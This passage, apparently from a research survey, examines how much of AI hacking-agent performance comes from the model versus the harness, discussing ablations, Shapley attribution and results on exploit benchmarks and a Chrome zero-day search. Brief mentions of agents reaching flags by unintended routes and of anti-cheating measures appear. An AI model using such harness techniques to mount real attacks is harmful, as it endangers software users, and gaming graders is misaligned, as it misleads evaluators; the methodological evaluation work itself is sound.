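Mayoral-Vilches, Balassone and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Cybersecurity SuperIntelligence (CSI)*, ran one mid-range model in five harnesses on 33 capture-the-flag challenges from Cybench, a public benchmark. The model solved between seven and 15, depending on the harness. All five harnesses had the same time limits, but the weakest one also stopped a run after $10 or 100 turns, while another allowed 300 turns. Total spending ranged from $727 to $5,122. These different limits and budgets may explain some of the gap in scores. The team had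 also developed one harness by repeatedly rewriting it and keeping the versions that scored better on Cybench items. That could have given it an unfair advantage, although it solved only ten challenges.

Even with equal budgets, whole harnesses differ in dozens of ways at once, so this design cannot show which difference mattered.

### Removing parts of a harness

An ablation can help separate the model's contribution from the harness's. In *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026) removed the handcrafted parts of a bug-finding system built around a very small model, and the number of planted bugs the system confirmed by crashing the program fell from nine to zero. The small model needed those parts, but a stronger model might have found some of the bugs without them.

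An ablation is informative only if the agent was using the part that was removed. *MedicalHarness* includes a small harness with three parts that the researchers can switch off separately: summaries of older history, a plan shown at every turn, and direct access to tools. In the product harnesses they also tested, summarising happened in only 2% to 5% of runs, so switching it off there would have made it look almost useless. The researchers therefore reduced the amount of text the model could receive at once, so that long runs would need summaries.

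Removing a component can also change the resources an agent uses. Without a retry loop, for example, the agent makes fewer attempts and uses less compute. *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* recommends that component tests state what a component changes, which outcome it affects and what resources it uses.

Removing one part at a time, the usual approach, can mislead when parts affect each other. *More Is Not Always Better* (Liu, 2026) tested all 32 combinations of planning, tool use, memory, structured reasoning and reflection (the model reviewing its own last step). The main test used a small, older model, Llama-3.1-8B, on questions that require information from several documents, with scores from 0 to 1. Adding reflection to an agent with only tool use lowered its score from 0.284 to 0.212, but adding it to an agent that already had structured reasoning raised the score from 0.217 to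 0.271.

These scores came from one run of each combination. Over ten repetitions, adding reflection to tool use alone still clearly lowered the score, but by a smaller amount (0.040), while the benefit in the other case shrank to 0.005. Reflection's effect still depended on the other parts, but the large reversal was probably mostly due to chance. Testing every combination also quickly requires many runs, because each additional part doubles the number of combinations.

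### The full grid

The most informative design runs every model in every harness. *MedicalHarness* did this with five models, five harnesses, 107 tasks and three repetitions, for 8,025 runs in total. It describes each average score as a sum:

$$y_{mh} = \mu + \alpha_m + \beta_h + \gamma_{mh} + \text{noise}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average of all the scores, $\alpha_m$ is how far model *m* is above or below that average, $\beta_h$ is the same for harness *h*, and $\gamma_{mh}$ is the interaction, which is what remains of that pair's score after the other three terms are subtracted.

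In the invented example, the overall average is 40%. The new model averages 55%, so its effect is +15 points. The strong harness averages 50%, so its effect is +10 points. Adding both effects to the overall average predicts 65% for the new model in the strong harness. It scored 60%, so the interaction term is −5 points.

The interaction is the difference between the strong harness's gains on the two models. It adds 10 points to the new model and 30 to the old one, so the interaction is −20 points. (Comparing the new model's lead over the old one, 20 points in the strong harness and 40 in the simple one, also gives −20.) One possible reason is that the strong harness keeps track of a plan, which the new model can already do on its own.

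Another possibility is that percentages leave less room for improvement near the top. Evaluators can check this by comparing odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The strong harness multiplies the old model's odds by 6 and the new model's by only 1.5, so the interaction remains.

Researchers often report each source's share of the total variation, which they calculate by squaring the effects and adding them up over the grid. In the example, the model accounts for 64%, the harness for 29% and the interaction for 7%. The interaction cuts the benefit of the new model in half, even though its share is small.

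The shares also depend on which models and harnesses are in the grid. If all the models are similar, the harness will seem to matter more. On the tasks in *MedicalHarness* that require finding facts in long patient histories, changing the harness produced 0.64 times as much variance as changing the model with all five models included, but 1.45 times as much with only three. Readers therefore need to know which models and harnesses were compared to interpret a claim that the harness explains a certain percentage of performance.

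### Dividing the gain between model and harness

People often want a single estimate of how much of the 50-point gain came from the model and how much from the harness. One way to get it from the grid's four scores is to upgrade one component at a time, in both orders, and average the results. If the model is upgraded first, it adds 40 points and the harness then adds 10. If the harness is upgraded first, it adds 30 points and the model then adds 20. The average contribution is 30 points for the model and 20 for the harness.

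This average is the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint gain among the players who produced it. For *n* players, *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about images, uses the standard formula:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

$N$ is the set of all players, and $v(S)$ is the gain when only the players in the group $S$ take part. The bracket is what player $i$ adds to that group. The fraction is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. *Who's the MVP?* (2025) used the method to assign credit to agent modules such as planning and reflection, and Liu used it for the five harness parts.

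*Compositional RL* (2026) explains that the Shapley value is the only rule that meets four conditions: the shares add up to the total gain, interchangeable players get equal shares, a player that never changes the result gets nothing, and a player's share in a combined game is the sum of its shares in the separate games. This uniqueness depends on accepting the conditions and first choosing the players and the baseline from which the gain is measured.

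In the two-player case, the method splits the interaction equally between the players. The model's 40 points and the harness's 30 add up to 70, which is 20 more than the two gain together, so the method subtracts 10 from each. But the four scores don't require an equal split. A company that had the strong harness before it trained the new model could reasonably say that the model added 20 points. If it had the new model first, it could say 40. Without an interaction, both orders would give the same answer.

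The model's Shapley value can also depend on how evaluators divide the system into parts. Suppose the strong harness consists of a memory and a retry system, and each helps a model only when the other is present. If evaluators count these as two players instead of one, the model's Shapley value rises from 30 to about 33 points, although no score has changed. Publishing the four scores is more useful, because readers can then work out the comparison that applies to them.

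### Why a common harness may favour one model

Running all models in the same harness can be unfair, because a model's training may have prepared it for one harness in particular. Mu, Shen and Shu (2026), in *Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness*, trained a small model on simple web tasks in one harness and then reversed the order of the fields in the data it received. The information, available actions and correct decisions all stayed the same, but the model's success rate fell from 85.0% to 19.2%. Other changes had much less effect. When the available actions were shown as a list, for instance, the rate was 86.0%. A large model trained in many harnesses would probably be less fragile, but the experiment shows that a model's performance can depend on details that seem irrelevant.

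In another experiment, Mu and colleagues gave the trained model a harness that let it make two clicks at once. Its success rate fell at first, but after more training in the new harness, it did better than a model given the same amount of extra training in the old one. Testing a model in a new harness without retraining it therefore measures both what the harness makes possible and how well the model can use it. In coding, *CoTrace* (2026) reports that a model fine-tuned on example solutions fixed 24.7% of the problems in a minimal outside harness and 35.0% in the harness that the researchers had developed alongside the model.

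The harness may also have been built around one model's weaknesses. *Reinforcement Building* (Lbath, Delaitre and colleagues, 2026) automatically designed harnesses for agents that repair software vulnerabilities. In a basic harness, Gemma-4-31B often repeated the same commands until it ran out of steps, while the smaller Gemma-4-E4B usually gave up early. The harness designed for the larger model interrupts these loops, and the one designed for the smaller model tells it not to finish until a test confirms the repair. Each model gained most from its own harness, so using either harness for both would have favoured the model it was designed for.

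Running each model in its developer's own harness is not necessarily fairer than running them all in a shared one. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) points out that companies design these harnesses for their own products, which may not resemble the tasks in a test. In *HarnessOpt-Bench* (2026), where models tried to improve other agents' harnesses, the developers' own harnesses won only 10 of 20 comparisons with one shared harness and 6 of 20 with another. Evaluators have to test whether a harness suits a model, because they cannot assume it does just because the same company made both.

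### The same harness or the best one

A fair comparison can mean using the same harness for all models or using the best available harness for each. The first shows what happens when someone replaces only the model, and the second shows how much a skilled user could get out of each model. OpenAI recommends the first for controlled comparisons and the second for claims about what a model is capable of. It wants evaluators to label the second kind as a comparison of systems.

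In the invented example, both models do best in the strong harness, so the best-harness rule gives 60% for the new model and 40% for the old one. Suppose engineers then build a third harness for the old model, which reaches 55% in it. The gap between the best results falls from 20 points to five. The same-harness comparisons still correctly show that the new model is better in both of the original harnesses. But a government that wants to know what attackers would gain from access to the new model should care more about the five-point gap, provided that attackers could build or obtain the third harness.

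The best-harness rule is harder to apply because nobody can be sure they have found the best harness. A company may spend far more time tuning the harness for its own model than for a competitor's, much as fuzzing researchers compared well-tuned new fuzzers with poorly configured old ones. Evaluators can set the same limits on tuning time and compute for each model, but this won't necessarily bring the models equally close to their best performance.

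A compromise is to choose a small set of harnesses in advance and run every model in all of them. OpenAI gives the example of METR, an independent evaluation organisation, which uses a few reusable harnesses across its tests. OpenAI also suggests its own Codex CLI as a shared harness for coding tests. Codex CLI is open source, so anyone can inspect it, but adding a harness from another developer would be sensible in case OpenAI's models have had more training with Codex CLI.

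### Runs, tasks and margins of error

A grid with one run per cell cannot distinguish an interaction from luck. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports that the same model in the same harness scored 73.3% on 15 customer-service tasks and 86.7% on a full rerun, a difference of two tasks.

Repeating the same tasks does not remove the uncertainty that comes from the choice of tasks. If the aim is to measure hacking ability in general, the tasks are a sample, and another sample would give different scores. The steps of a cyber range are not a substitute for more tasks, because an agent that gets stuck at one step may never reach the later ones.

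Estimating an interaction requires especially large samples because the estimate combines the sampling errors of four scores. Suppose the evaluators test each combination in the example on a different random sample of 100 tasks. The 95% interval for the interaction of −20 points then runs from about −38 to −2. With 33 tasks per combination, it runs from about −51 to +11, so the evaluators could not rule out an interaction of zero.

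Using the same tasks for every combination usually helps, because differences in difficulty partly cancel out. For each task, evaluators calculate how much the harness helped the new model, subtract how much it helped the old model, and average the results across tasks. They can bootstrap an interval by resampling tasks rather than runs. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used this method to test nine interactions on 500 coding tasks, and corrected for the number of tests.

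McNemar's test can be used for a simple comparison of two agents. It counts only the tasks that one agent solved and the other did not. Suppose one agent solves 60 of 100 tasks and another solves 50. If both solved the same 45 tasks, there are 15 that only the first agent solved and five that only the second solved. The *p*-value is about 0.04, so the difference is significant at the usual 5% level. If they have only 30 solved tasks in common, the split is 30 to 20 and the *p*-value is about 0.20. The total scores are the same in both cases, so evaluators should publish the result for each task.

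Adding tasks does not solve the problem of testing in too few harnesses. Ten thousand tasks in one harness will give a very precise measurement of any advantage that the harness gives to a particular model, but the advantage will still be there. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, express this as a limit on how reliably a test can rank models:

$$\text{highest possible reliability} = \frac{\sigma^2_{M}}{\sigma^2_{M} + \sigma^2_{MH}/n_h}$$

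$\sigma^2_{M}$ is the variance from lasting differences between models, $\sigma^2_{MH}$ is the variance from the interaction, and $n_h$ is the number of harnesses. The number of tasks does not appear in the formula. On one web-browsing benchmark, Hardy and colleagues estimated that unlimited additional tasks would raise the reliability of the model ranking only from 0.148 to 0.153, on a scale from 0 to 1. Such estimates are rough because most of the nine benchmarks in their main analysis had only two harnesses each, but the reason for the limit does not depend on the estimates.

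Finally, evaluators should tune a harness on one set of tasks and score it on another, as Böhme and colleagues suggested for fuzzers. Lbath and colleagues used 153 vulnerabilities to develop changes, another 40 to decide which changes to keep, and three separate benchmarks for the final scores. They also reran the winning change before accepting it, because the best of several noisy results is probably partly lucky. The proposed changes failed these checks in 17 of 22 rounds. Some of the rejected changes had looked slightly helpful, and others had made the agent much worse.

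### Estimating harness effects from incomplete data

Few organisations can afford a full grid, but public leaderboards contain results for many combinations of model and harness. Researchers have begun to analyse these with item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of students and the difficulty of questions at the same time. Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, divides an agent's ability into parts:

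$$\log\frac{P(y_{aj}=1)}{1-P(y_{aj}=1)} = \beta_0 + \mu_{m(a)} + \gamma_{h(a)} + \delta_a - \mathbf{x}_j^{\top}\boldsymbol{\beta} - \varepsilon_j$$

The left side is the logarithm of the odds that agent run *a* solves task *j*. On the right, $\beta_0$ is a starting level, $\mu_{m(a)}$ is the effect of the run's model, $\gamma_{h(a)}$ is the effect of its harness, and $\delta_a$ is an adjustment for that particular pair of model and harness. The last two terms describe the task's difficulty. The term $\mathbf{x}_j^{\top}\boldsymbol{\beta}$ is the part that known features explain, such as the software project the task comes from, and $\varepsilon_j$ is the rest.

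This is a mixed model, meaning it treats the model, harness, pair and leftover task effects as random draws from bell curves and estimates each curve's width. The widths show how much of the variation in ability comes from each source. To test whether the pair matters, Bulut refits the equation without $\delta_a$ and checks how much worse it describes the data.

The calculation produces an answer even when the data cannot support one. Bulut applied it to 166 runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems. The model seemed to account for 53% of the variation in ability, the harness for 38% and the particular combination of the two for 9%. But 93 of the 111 models appeared in only one harness, so for most runs the data could not show whether a good result came from the model or the harness. Bulut then kept only the 35 runs in which every model appeared in at least two harnesses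 and every harness had at least two models. The model's share rose to 81%, while the harness's fell to 14% and the combination's to 5%. These shares are still uncertain, with a 95% interval of 2% to 39% for the harness.

As in the invented grid, a small share can matter in practice. In those 35 runs, a typical pair effect was large enough to raise an agent's success rate from 50% to about 64%. Not all of this is true interaction, because $\delta_a$ also includes luck and unrecorded differences, such as a newer version of the harness or a larger number of attempts. It can also include errors in the data. Two runs had files that contradicted their reported scores, and including them would have made the pair variance more than five times as large.

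Bulut also warns that none of these effects is causal, because the teams that submitted results chose their models and harnesses together. A team with a strong model may also have better engineers, and the calculation could attribute the engineers' work to the model. Bulut proposes running every new model in one reference harness and a few strong models in every new harness, which takes fewer runs than testing every model in every harness.

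## What controlled comparisons have found

Published experiments on hacking agents usually vary the harness or the model, but not both. Researchers who vary the harness tend to report that it makes a very large difference, while those who vary the model find equally large differences between models. Much of the apparent disagreement arises because the two groups have mostly used different models and different kinds of task.

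### A very small model in a large harness

The harness accounted for almost all of the system's performance in a bug-finding experiment by Riegler and colleagues. They wrote a C program of about 550 lines and planted nine bugs in it, each of a different type. They also included safe uses of functions that often cause bugs, to mislead any method that relies only on suspicious names. The model had 1.2 billion parameters, and the full system finished its search in about four minutes on a laptop.

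The full harness works in two phases. Several copies of the model, each with its own role, first examine the source code using fixed text patterns that match common kinds of dangerous code. A fuzzer then runs the program with a sanitizer switched on, using seeds the researchers wrote by hand and mutations the model suggests. The harness found all nine bugs with seven copies of the model and six bugs with three copies.

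The researchers then switched off the text patterns, the handwritten seeds and a step that sorted findings into standard bug types. The model had to write its own test inputs, and none of them crashed the program. Some broke off partway, and others contained placeholder text. The model also cited six lines of code as suspicious. Two contained planted bugs, and it named the bug type correctly for one.

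Nine against zero slightly overstates the gap because the two figures rely on different oracles. In the full harness, fuzzing found seven of the bugs, and source code searches found the other two. If a correctly cited line counts as a find, the model scores two without the handcrafted parts, so nine against two is the fairer comparison.

It is also unclear whether the full harness needed the model. The only bug credited to the model's reading of the code was a set of hardcoded login details, which an ordinary text search had also found. The model's suggested mutations may have helped the fuzzer, but the fuzzing relied mainly on handwritten seeds. Running the harness without the model would have answered the question, but neither of the two configurations did this.

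Riegler and colleagues report several limits of their experiment. They developed the harness over five versions against the same nine bugs, and added a search for one specific pattern to catch the last bug. In an earlier version, the evaluation code read the answers from comments in the program, which produced a false score of 100%. The model's own results were also unstable, and with the same settings it could cite none of the planted bugs in one run and four in another. They tested only one size of model. The experiment shows that a system can get a perfect score when its model contributes almost nothing, but it gives no reason to expect that a frontier model and its harness would contribute in similar proportions.

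### Five harnesses around one model

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues found a smaller but still considerable harness effect with a stronger model. Scores in their Cybench test ranged from seven to 15 of the 33 challenges, depending on the harness. Claude Code and Codex CLI, two mature harnesses from competing companies, tied for the top score with a model that neither company had made. They had 14 of their 15 solved challenges in common, but Claude Code cost three times as much to run.

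The researchers combined four of the harnesses, leaving out one tested separately. They first counted every challenge that at least one of the four had solved. Next, they ran all four in parallel on each challenge and stopped when any found the flag. Finally, they repeated the parallel run with a shared file, which they call a blackboard, where the agents could leave notes for one another.

| Setup | Solved, of 33 | Running time | Cost |
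|---|---|---|---|
| Codex CLI alone | 15 | 18.4 hours | $1,713 |
| Claude Code alone | 15 | 26.8 hours | $5,122 |
| Four separate runs, results pooled | 17 | 91.5 hours | $8,841 |
| Four in parallel, no communication | 17 | 24.0 hours | $7,322 |
| Four in parallel, shared notes | 19 | 20.2 hours | $5,480 |

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues conclude that the best harness is a combination of different ones. But four attempts would probably beat one even if all four used the same harness, and they ran each harness only once on each challenge, so they had no control for this. They acknowledge that with repeated runs, other harnesses might solve some of the challenges that only one appeared able to solve.

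Extra attempts can easily have an effect this large. Suppose a harness has a 30% chance of solving a challenge in one run. Its chance of solving it at least once in four runs is $1 - 0.7^4$, or about 76%. If six of the 33 challenges are like this, the expected number of those six solved rises from 1.8 to 4.6, a bigger gain than the pooled results' two-challenge lead over Codex CLI.

The study's own results show signs of this kind of luck. In the parallel run without communication, the agents solved a challenge that all four harnesses had failed the first time, and failed one that Codex CLI had solved. The closest thing to the missing control is a separate test in an appendix, run with different limits, in which the same model had up to three attempts at each challenge. It solved 16 of the 33, one fewer than the four harnesses together. At the prices in the table, three full runs of Codex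 CLI would cost about $5,140, slightly less than the setup with shared notes.

The evidence that sharing notes helped is weaker still. The paper lists five challenges that the agents solved with the blackboard but not in the parallel run without it. CAI, which never read or wrote a note, was the winning harness on three of them. The counts are also inconsistent, since gaining five challenges and losing one would raise the total from 17 to 21, not 19. Another table in the appendix shows the same four harnesses solving 29 challenges between them, perhaps because it predates the team's tighter protections against cheating. The difference between seven and 15 is probably a real harness effect, even allowing for the weakest harness's tighter limits on spending and turns, but the increase from 17 to 19 could easily disappear in a rerun.

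### Searching automatically for a better harness

*Synthesizing Multi-Agent Harnesses for Vulnerability Discovery* (Liu, Shou and colleagues, 2026) presents AgentFlow, a system that designs harnesses by trial and error. AgentFlow can change the number of agents, their prompts and tools, the messages they exchange and the order in which they work. A model proposes a harness, and AgentFlow runs it on a set of tasks. The model then uses the results, including any crash reports and coverage data, to diagnose what went wrong and propose the next version.

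*Daily Scholar Papers Report* (2026), a digest of new research, describes tests of AgentFlow, which searches over prompts, tools and the connections between agents. The first test used TerminalBench-2, a general benchmark of 89 long command-line tasks. With Claude Opus 4.6 as the model throughout, AgentFlow raised the score from 35.2% to 84.3%. In an ablation, the score fell to 51.8% when the search could not change prompts, 71.9% when it could not change tools, and 76.4% when it could not change the connections. These losses add up to 52.8 points, more than the total gain of 49.1, so they can't be treated as separate shares of that gain. For instance, a new tool may be of little use until a prompt tells the agent when to call it.

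This is a very large harness effect for a strong model, but some of it may be specific to the benchmark. AgentFlow chose between harnesses by their pass rate on the benchmark's 89 tasks, so the winning harness was probably somewhat tuned to them. It beat the next-best harness by 2.9 percentage points, or between two and three tasks.

The AgentFlow team also states that, with the model held fixed, the choice of harness moves scores on this benchmark from 20% to 80%, a range people often cite as evidence that the harness matters more than the model. According to Riegler and colleagues, the range covers publicly ranked harnesses, so it compares leaderboard entries and should not be read as an experiment with equal compute. A harness that retries often or runs several agents in parallel can use many times as many tokens as a simple one. The range also depends heavily on the worst entry. In Wizwand's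 *Vulnerability Discovery on TerminalBench 2 snapshot 2026-04-17*, a list of results for Opus 4.6, the ten best harnesses score between 65.6% and 84.3%. Choosing among those ten could change the score by up to 19 points, which is substantial but far less than the 60-point range AgentFlow reports.

AgentFlow's second test was a real search for bugs in the Chrome browser, using the open-weight model Kimi K2.5. The search found ten zero-days. Google's reward programme for Chrome bugs accepted all ten, and two received the highest severity rating. Riegler and colleagues report that the search used 192 graphics processors for seven days, or about 32,000 processor-hours. The result matters for policy because it shows that a model anyone can download can find serious flaws in some of the most heavily tested software. The test did not measure how much the harness added, which would require running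 the same model in a simple harness for the same 32,000 processor-hours and counting the bugs.

Specialised harnesses seem to help more with proving that a bug is real than with finding it. *Agentic Vulnerability Reasoning on COTS Binaries* (2026) tested agents on commercial Windows software without its source code. General coding agents found vulnerabilities almost as well as specialised ones, but struggled to produce inputs that demonstrated the bugs in a debugger. Once given specialised tools for exploring and debugging compiled programs, the general agents became competitive at that too. AnyPoC, a system covered in *Daily Scholar Papers Report*, uses separate agents to check a bug report, write a test for it and rerun the test independently. It produced 1.3 times as many valid tests for real bugs as Claude Code and Codex, and rejected 9.8 times as many false reports.

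### Firefox exploits and the OSS-Fuzz ladder

The largest differences between models come from tests of exploit writing. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compares Anthropic's models on bugs in Firefox's JavaScript engine, the part of the browser that runs code from web pages. Claude Opus 4.6 had found these bugs, and Mozilla had since fixed them. When Anthropic asked Opus 4.6 to turn them into working exploits, it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. In a rerun of the experiment, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times and got partway to an exploit another 29 times.

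If Mythos Preview were no better than Opus 4.6, it would have needed about 90 times as many attempts, or tens of thousands, to reach 181 successes. Chance and unequal numbers of attempts are therefore unlikely to explain the gap. However, the 181 successes may include repeated exploits of the same bug, because a model that has exploited a bug once may be able to do it again in a later attempt. This makes the figures better evidence of the difference between the two models than of the share of Firefox bugs that Mythos Preview could exploit. Opus 4.6 could find the bugs but almost never exploit them, which a single score for both skills would hide.

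Anthropic's second comparison covers far more software. It uses about 1,000 open-source projects from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that continuously fuzzes them. The projects have roughly 7,000 entry points where outside data comes in, and Anthropic runs a model once on each. It grades the worst crash the model causes on a five-tier scale, from a basic crash at tier 1 to complete control over what the program does next at tier 5.

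Opus 4.6 and the smaller Sonnet 4.6 each caused between 150 and 175 crashes at tier 1, about 100 at tier 2, one at tier 3 and none at tier 5. Mythos Preview caused 595 at the first two tiers, a little more than twice as many as either older model, along with a handful at tiers 3 and 4 and ten at tier 5. If Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview were equally likely to produce each of those ten, the probability that Mythos Preview would produce all of them is $(1/2)^{10}$, or about one in 1,000.

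One run per entry point is a sensible use of compute for comparing models, because luck on individual programs largely averages out over 7,000 of them. A single run would not be enough to show whether a model can break a particular program. The comparison assumes that Anthropic gave every model the same limits on each run. As with the Firefox test, a weakness is that the company that made the models also designed and ran the test.

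### Two academic benchmarks and one of Anthropic's own

In May 2026, Anthropic published results from tests that outside researchers designed. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes ExploitBench, which Seunghyun Lee and David Brumley built from 41 patched bugs in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. The agent gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch for the bug, and must write an exploit. Software then checks for 16 abilities, grouped into tiers. At the top tier, the exploit can run arbitrary code in the V8 process.

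Every model runs in the same harness with a limit of 300 turns. The harness has two versions, and each gets three trials. One version warns models that are nearing the limit and encourages models that stop early to continue. Anthropic ran its own models and gave the transcripts to the benchmark's creators, who checked them.

With both versions counted together, Mythos Preview reached the top tier on 21 of the 41 bugs, and no other model reached it on any. The models were much closer in the early stages. All could trigger the bugs, and Opus 4.6 and later models also made some progress inside the V8 sandbox, a barrier that confines the damage from a bug to one region of memory. Only Mythos Preview could escape the sandbox reliably, doing so for more than half of the bugs.

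The leaderboard also includes one model that was run in both the shared harness and a proprietary one. It reached the top tier on two of the 41 bugs in the proprietary harness and on none in the shared harness. That difference could be luck, because if the harnesses were equally good and their results differed on two bugs, both bugs would favour the same harness half the time. Even if the difference is real, the proprietary harness added two exploits, compared with the 21 that separate Mythos Preview from the other models in the shared harness. However, this is only one alternative harness, and its developers may not have put much effort into this kind of task.

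Cheng and colleagues also updated SCONE-bench, Anthropic's own test on smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency. The new version uses 12 real attacks that happened after the models' training data ends, so the models can't have memorised them. Each model gets eight attempts per contract in a simulation, and its score is the total value of the funds it takes. Mythos Preview took $35 million, about $15 million more than the next-best model, and was the only one to exploit all 12 contracts. This total is a noisy measure of ability, because one contract with a large balance can outweigh several others. Only Mythos Preview exploited one of the contracts, and only it and Opus 4.7 exploited another. These two contracts could account for much of the gap.

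ExploitGym is larger, with 898 tasks, and allows comparisons between models within two harnesses. Wang and colleagues gave each agent one two-hour attempt per task, with the target's standard defences off. The successes in the table exclude flags that an agent reached through an unintended vulnerability, and the last column shows results from rerunning the successful tasks with the defences on.

| Harness | Model | Flags | Successes | Successes with defences on |
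|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Claude Mythos Preview | 226 | 157 | 45 |
| Claude Code | Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 15 | 0 |
| Claude Code | Claude Opus 4.7 | 9 | 7 | 0 |
| Claude Code | GLM-5.1 | 11 | 4 | 0 |
| Codex CLI | GPT-5.5 | 210 | 120 | 21 |
| Codex CLI | GPT-5.4 | 65 | 54 | 3 |
| Gemini CLI | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 12 | 0 |

The best-controlled comparison here is between OpenAI's two models, which ran in the same version of Codex CLI with the same prompt and reasoning setting. GPT-5.5 had 120 successes and GPT-5.4 had 54. GPT-5.4 refused to attempt 36 tasks on safety grounds, but even if it had solved them all, it would have reached only 90. The gap was widest on the Linux kernel, where exploits are hardest to write. GPT-5.5 solved 22 of these tasks and GPT-5.4 solved one.

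The gap between Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 in Claude Code is larger, but Mythos Preview received an extra file of instructions. Cheng and colleagues nevertheless write that all models had identical prompts. The file is unlikely to explain the whole difference between 15 successes and 157, especially since ExploitBench found a similar gap with a single shared harness, but a reader can't tell how many of the 157 depended on it.

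Opus 4.7 did worse than the older Opus 4.6, which is hard to explain by a lack of skill. It often decided early that a bug was impossible to exploit, and it averaged 14 minutes per task, compared with 67 for Opus 4.6. The researchers had also given it a lower reasoning setting because it kept stopping early. Telling the model to keep trying, as one version of ExploitBench's harness does, is a simple change that might have raised its score. Its seven successes therefore reflect a tendency to give up, and may be a poor measure of what it could do in a more suitable harness.

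Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 ran in different harnesses, so comparing the models means comparing the harnesses too, and the result depends on the oracle. Mythos Preview had 31% more successes but only 8% more flags, because GPT-5.5 more often got in through a vulnerability other than the intended one. For someone worried about attacks, any way in is a success. The two models' successes were also judged differently. Two AI judges assessed most runs, with people settling disagreements, but Claude Code alone judged the runs of Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6. In a check against human experts, it wrongly accepted two of 28 exploits that used an unrelated bug. At that rate, about five of Mythos Preview's 157 successes would be mistakes, which is too few to matter here.

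Turning on the defences reduced every model's score and widened the relative gaps between models. Mythos Preview kept 29% of its successes, GPT-5.5 kept 18%, GPT-5.4 kept 6%, and the other four models kept none. More time also widened the gap between the two models for which Wang and colleagues extended the limit to six hours. Opus 4.6 made almost no progress after the first 30 minutes, while Mythos Preview was still adding exploits well after two hours.

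### Why long attacks enlarge small differences

In all these tests, the strongest models are modestly ahead on the first steps of an attack and far ahead on complete attacks. Part of the gap on complete attacks arises because the chances of completing each step multiply. If an attack has eight required steps, and a weaker model has a 50% chance of completing each one while a stronger model has an 80% chance, the stronger model's chance of completing the whole attack is $0.8^8$, or 17%, and the weaker model's is $0.5^8$, or 0.4%. The stronger model is therefore about 43 times as likely to complete the attack, though it is only 1.6 times as likely to complete each step.

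A ratio like 181 to 2 in the Firefox test could therefore result from a fairly ordinary improvement at each step. The difference still matters, because a partial exploit is of little use to an attacker, but the ratio is a poor guide to how much better one model is than another in general.

The same arithmetic applies to improvements in the harness. Suppose a better harness detects when a step has failed and lets the model retry it once. The weaker model's chance of completing a step rises from 50% to 75%, and the stronger model's from 80% to 96%.

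| | Simple harness | Harness with one retry per step |
|---|---|---|
| One step, weaker model | 50% | 75% |
| One step, stronger model | 80% | 96% |
| Eight steps, weaker model | 0.4% | 10% |
| Eight steps, stronger model | 17% | 72% |

On a one-step task, the harness's retry adds 25 percentage points to the weaker model's success rate and 16 to the stronger model's. On an eight-step task, the same retry adds about 10 points for the weaker model and 55 for the stronger one. The stronger model therefore gains less than the weaker one on the short task and much more on the long one. Measured in odds, the pattern reverses. The retry multiplies the weaker model's odds of success by 3 and the stronger model's by 6 on the short task, and by 28 and 13 respectively on the long task.

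In real attacks, some steps are much harder than others, and a second try helps little if the model repeats the same mistake or the agent can't tell that the first one failed. A model that completely lacks the skill for one of the steps will fail however many tries it gets. This may be why the proprietary harness on ExploitBench made so little difference, and why Opus 4.6 stopped making progress after half an hour.

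### Whether stronger models need less of a harness

Many people expect elaborate harnesses to matter less as models improve, because a capable model can plan, check its work and recover from errors on its own. The comparison on Windows software fits this expectation for finding bugs, where general coding agents did nearly as well as specialised ones. The AgentFlow experiments and those by Riegler and colleagues used different tasks and measures, so they don't show a trend, although they are sometimes cited as the two ends of one.

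Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues think that frontier models might reduce the differences between harnesses, but predict that the choice of harness will matter more on harder benchmarks, where the models are again at the limit of their ability. The arithmetic above gives some support to that prediction. It would also explain how a strong model like Opus 4.6 could gain 49 points from AgentFlow's search on long command-line tasks.

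Opus 4.6 appears in both groups of experiments. On TerminalBench-2, its score depended heavily on the harness. On exploit writing, it did poorly in every test: two successes in several hundred attempts on Firefox, 15 of 898 on ExploitGym and none of 41 at the top tier of ExploitBench. Exploit writing seems to require something that Opus 4.6 mostly lacked and Mythos Preview had. But none of these exploit tests gave Opus 4.6 a harness optimised with as much effort as the AgentFlow team spent on TerminalBench-2, so its true limit could be higher.

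The choice of experiment also affects which component appears to matter. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues used a mid-range model because a frontier model would have solved most of the easier challenges in any harness, leaving little variation to measure. Cheng and colleagues welcomed the new exploit benchmarks because existing ones were too easy for Mythos Preview. Older models score close to zero on such hard benchmarks in an ordinary harness, so the difference between models will look large. Each group had good reasons for its choice, but neither set of tasks is a fair sample of what an attacker might want to do.

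The evidence so far suggests that how much the model matters depends on the task. A good harness and a large compute budget can make up for much of a model's weakness in searching a large amount of code for bugs, when a sanitizer can confirm each one. The best evidence for this is the ten Chrome bugs found with AgentFlow, although that result has no baseline. For turning a bug into a working exploit, the model has mattered much more than any harness researchers have tried. Better harnesses would therefore probably narrow the gap AISI estimates between open-weight and closed models more for finding bugs than for writing exploits.

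Researchers could test this directly on ExploitBench by running Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview in both the shared harness and one optimised on other V8 bugs, with the same budget for all four combinations. If Opus 4.6 still failed on nearly all 41 bugs in the optimised harness, the case for crediting the difference to the model would be much stronger.

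## How the compute budget changes the result

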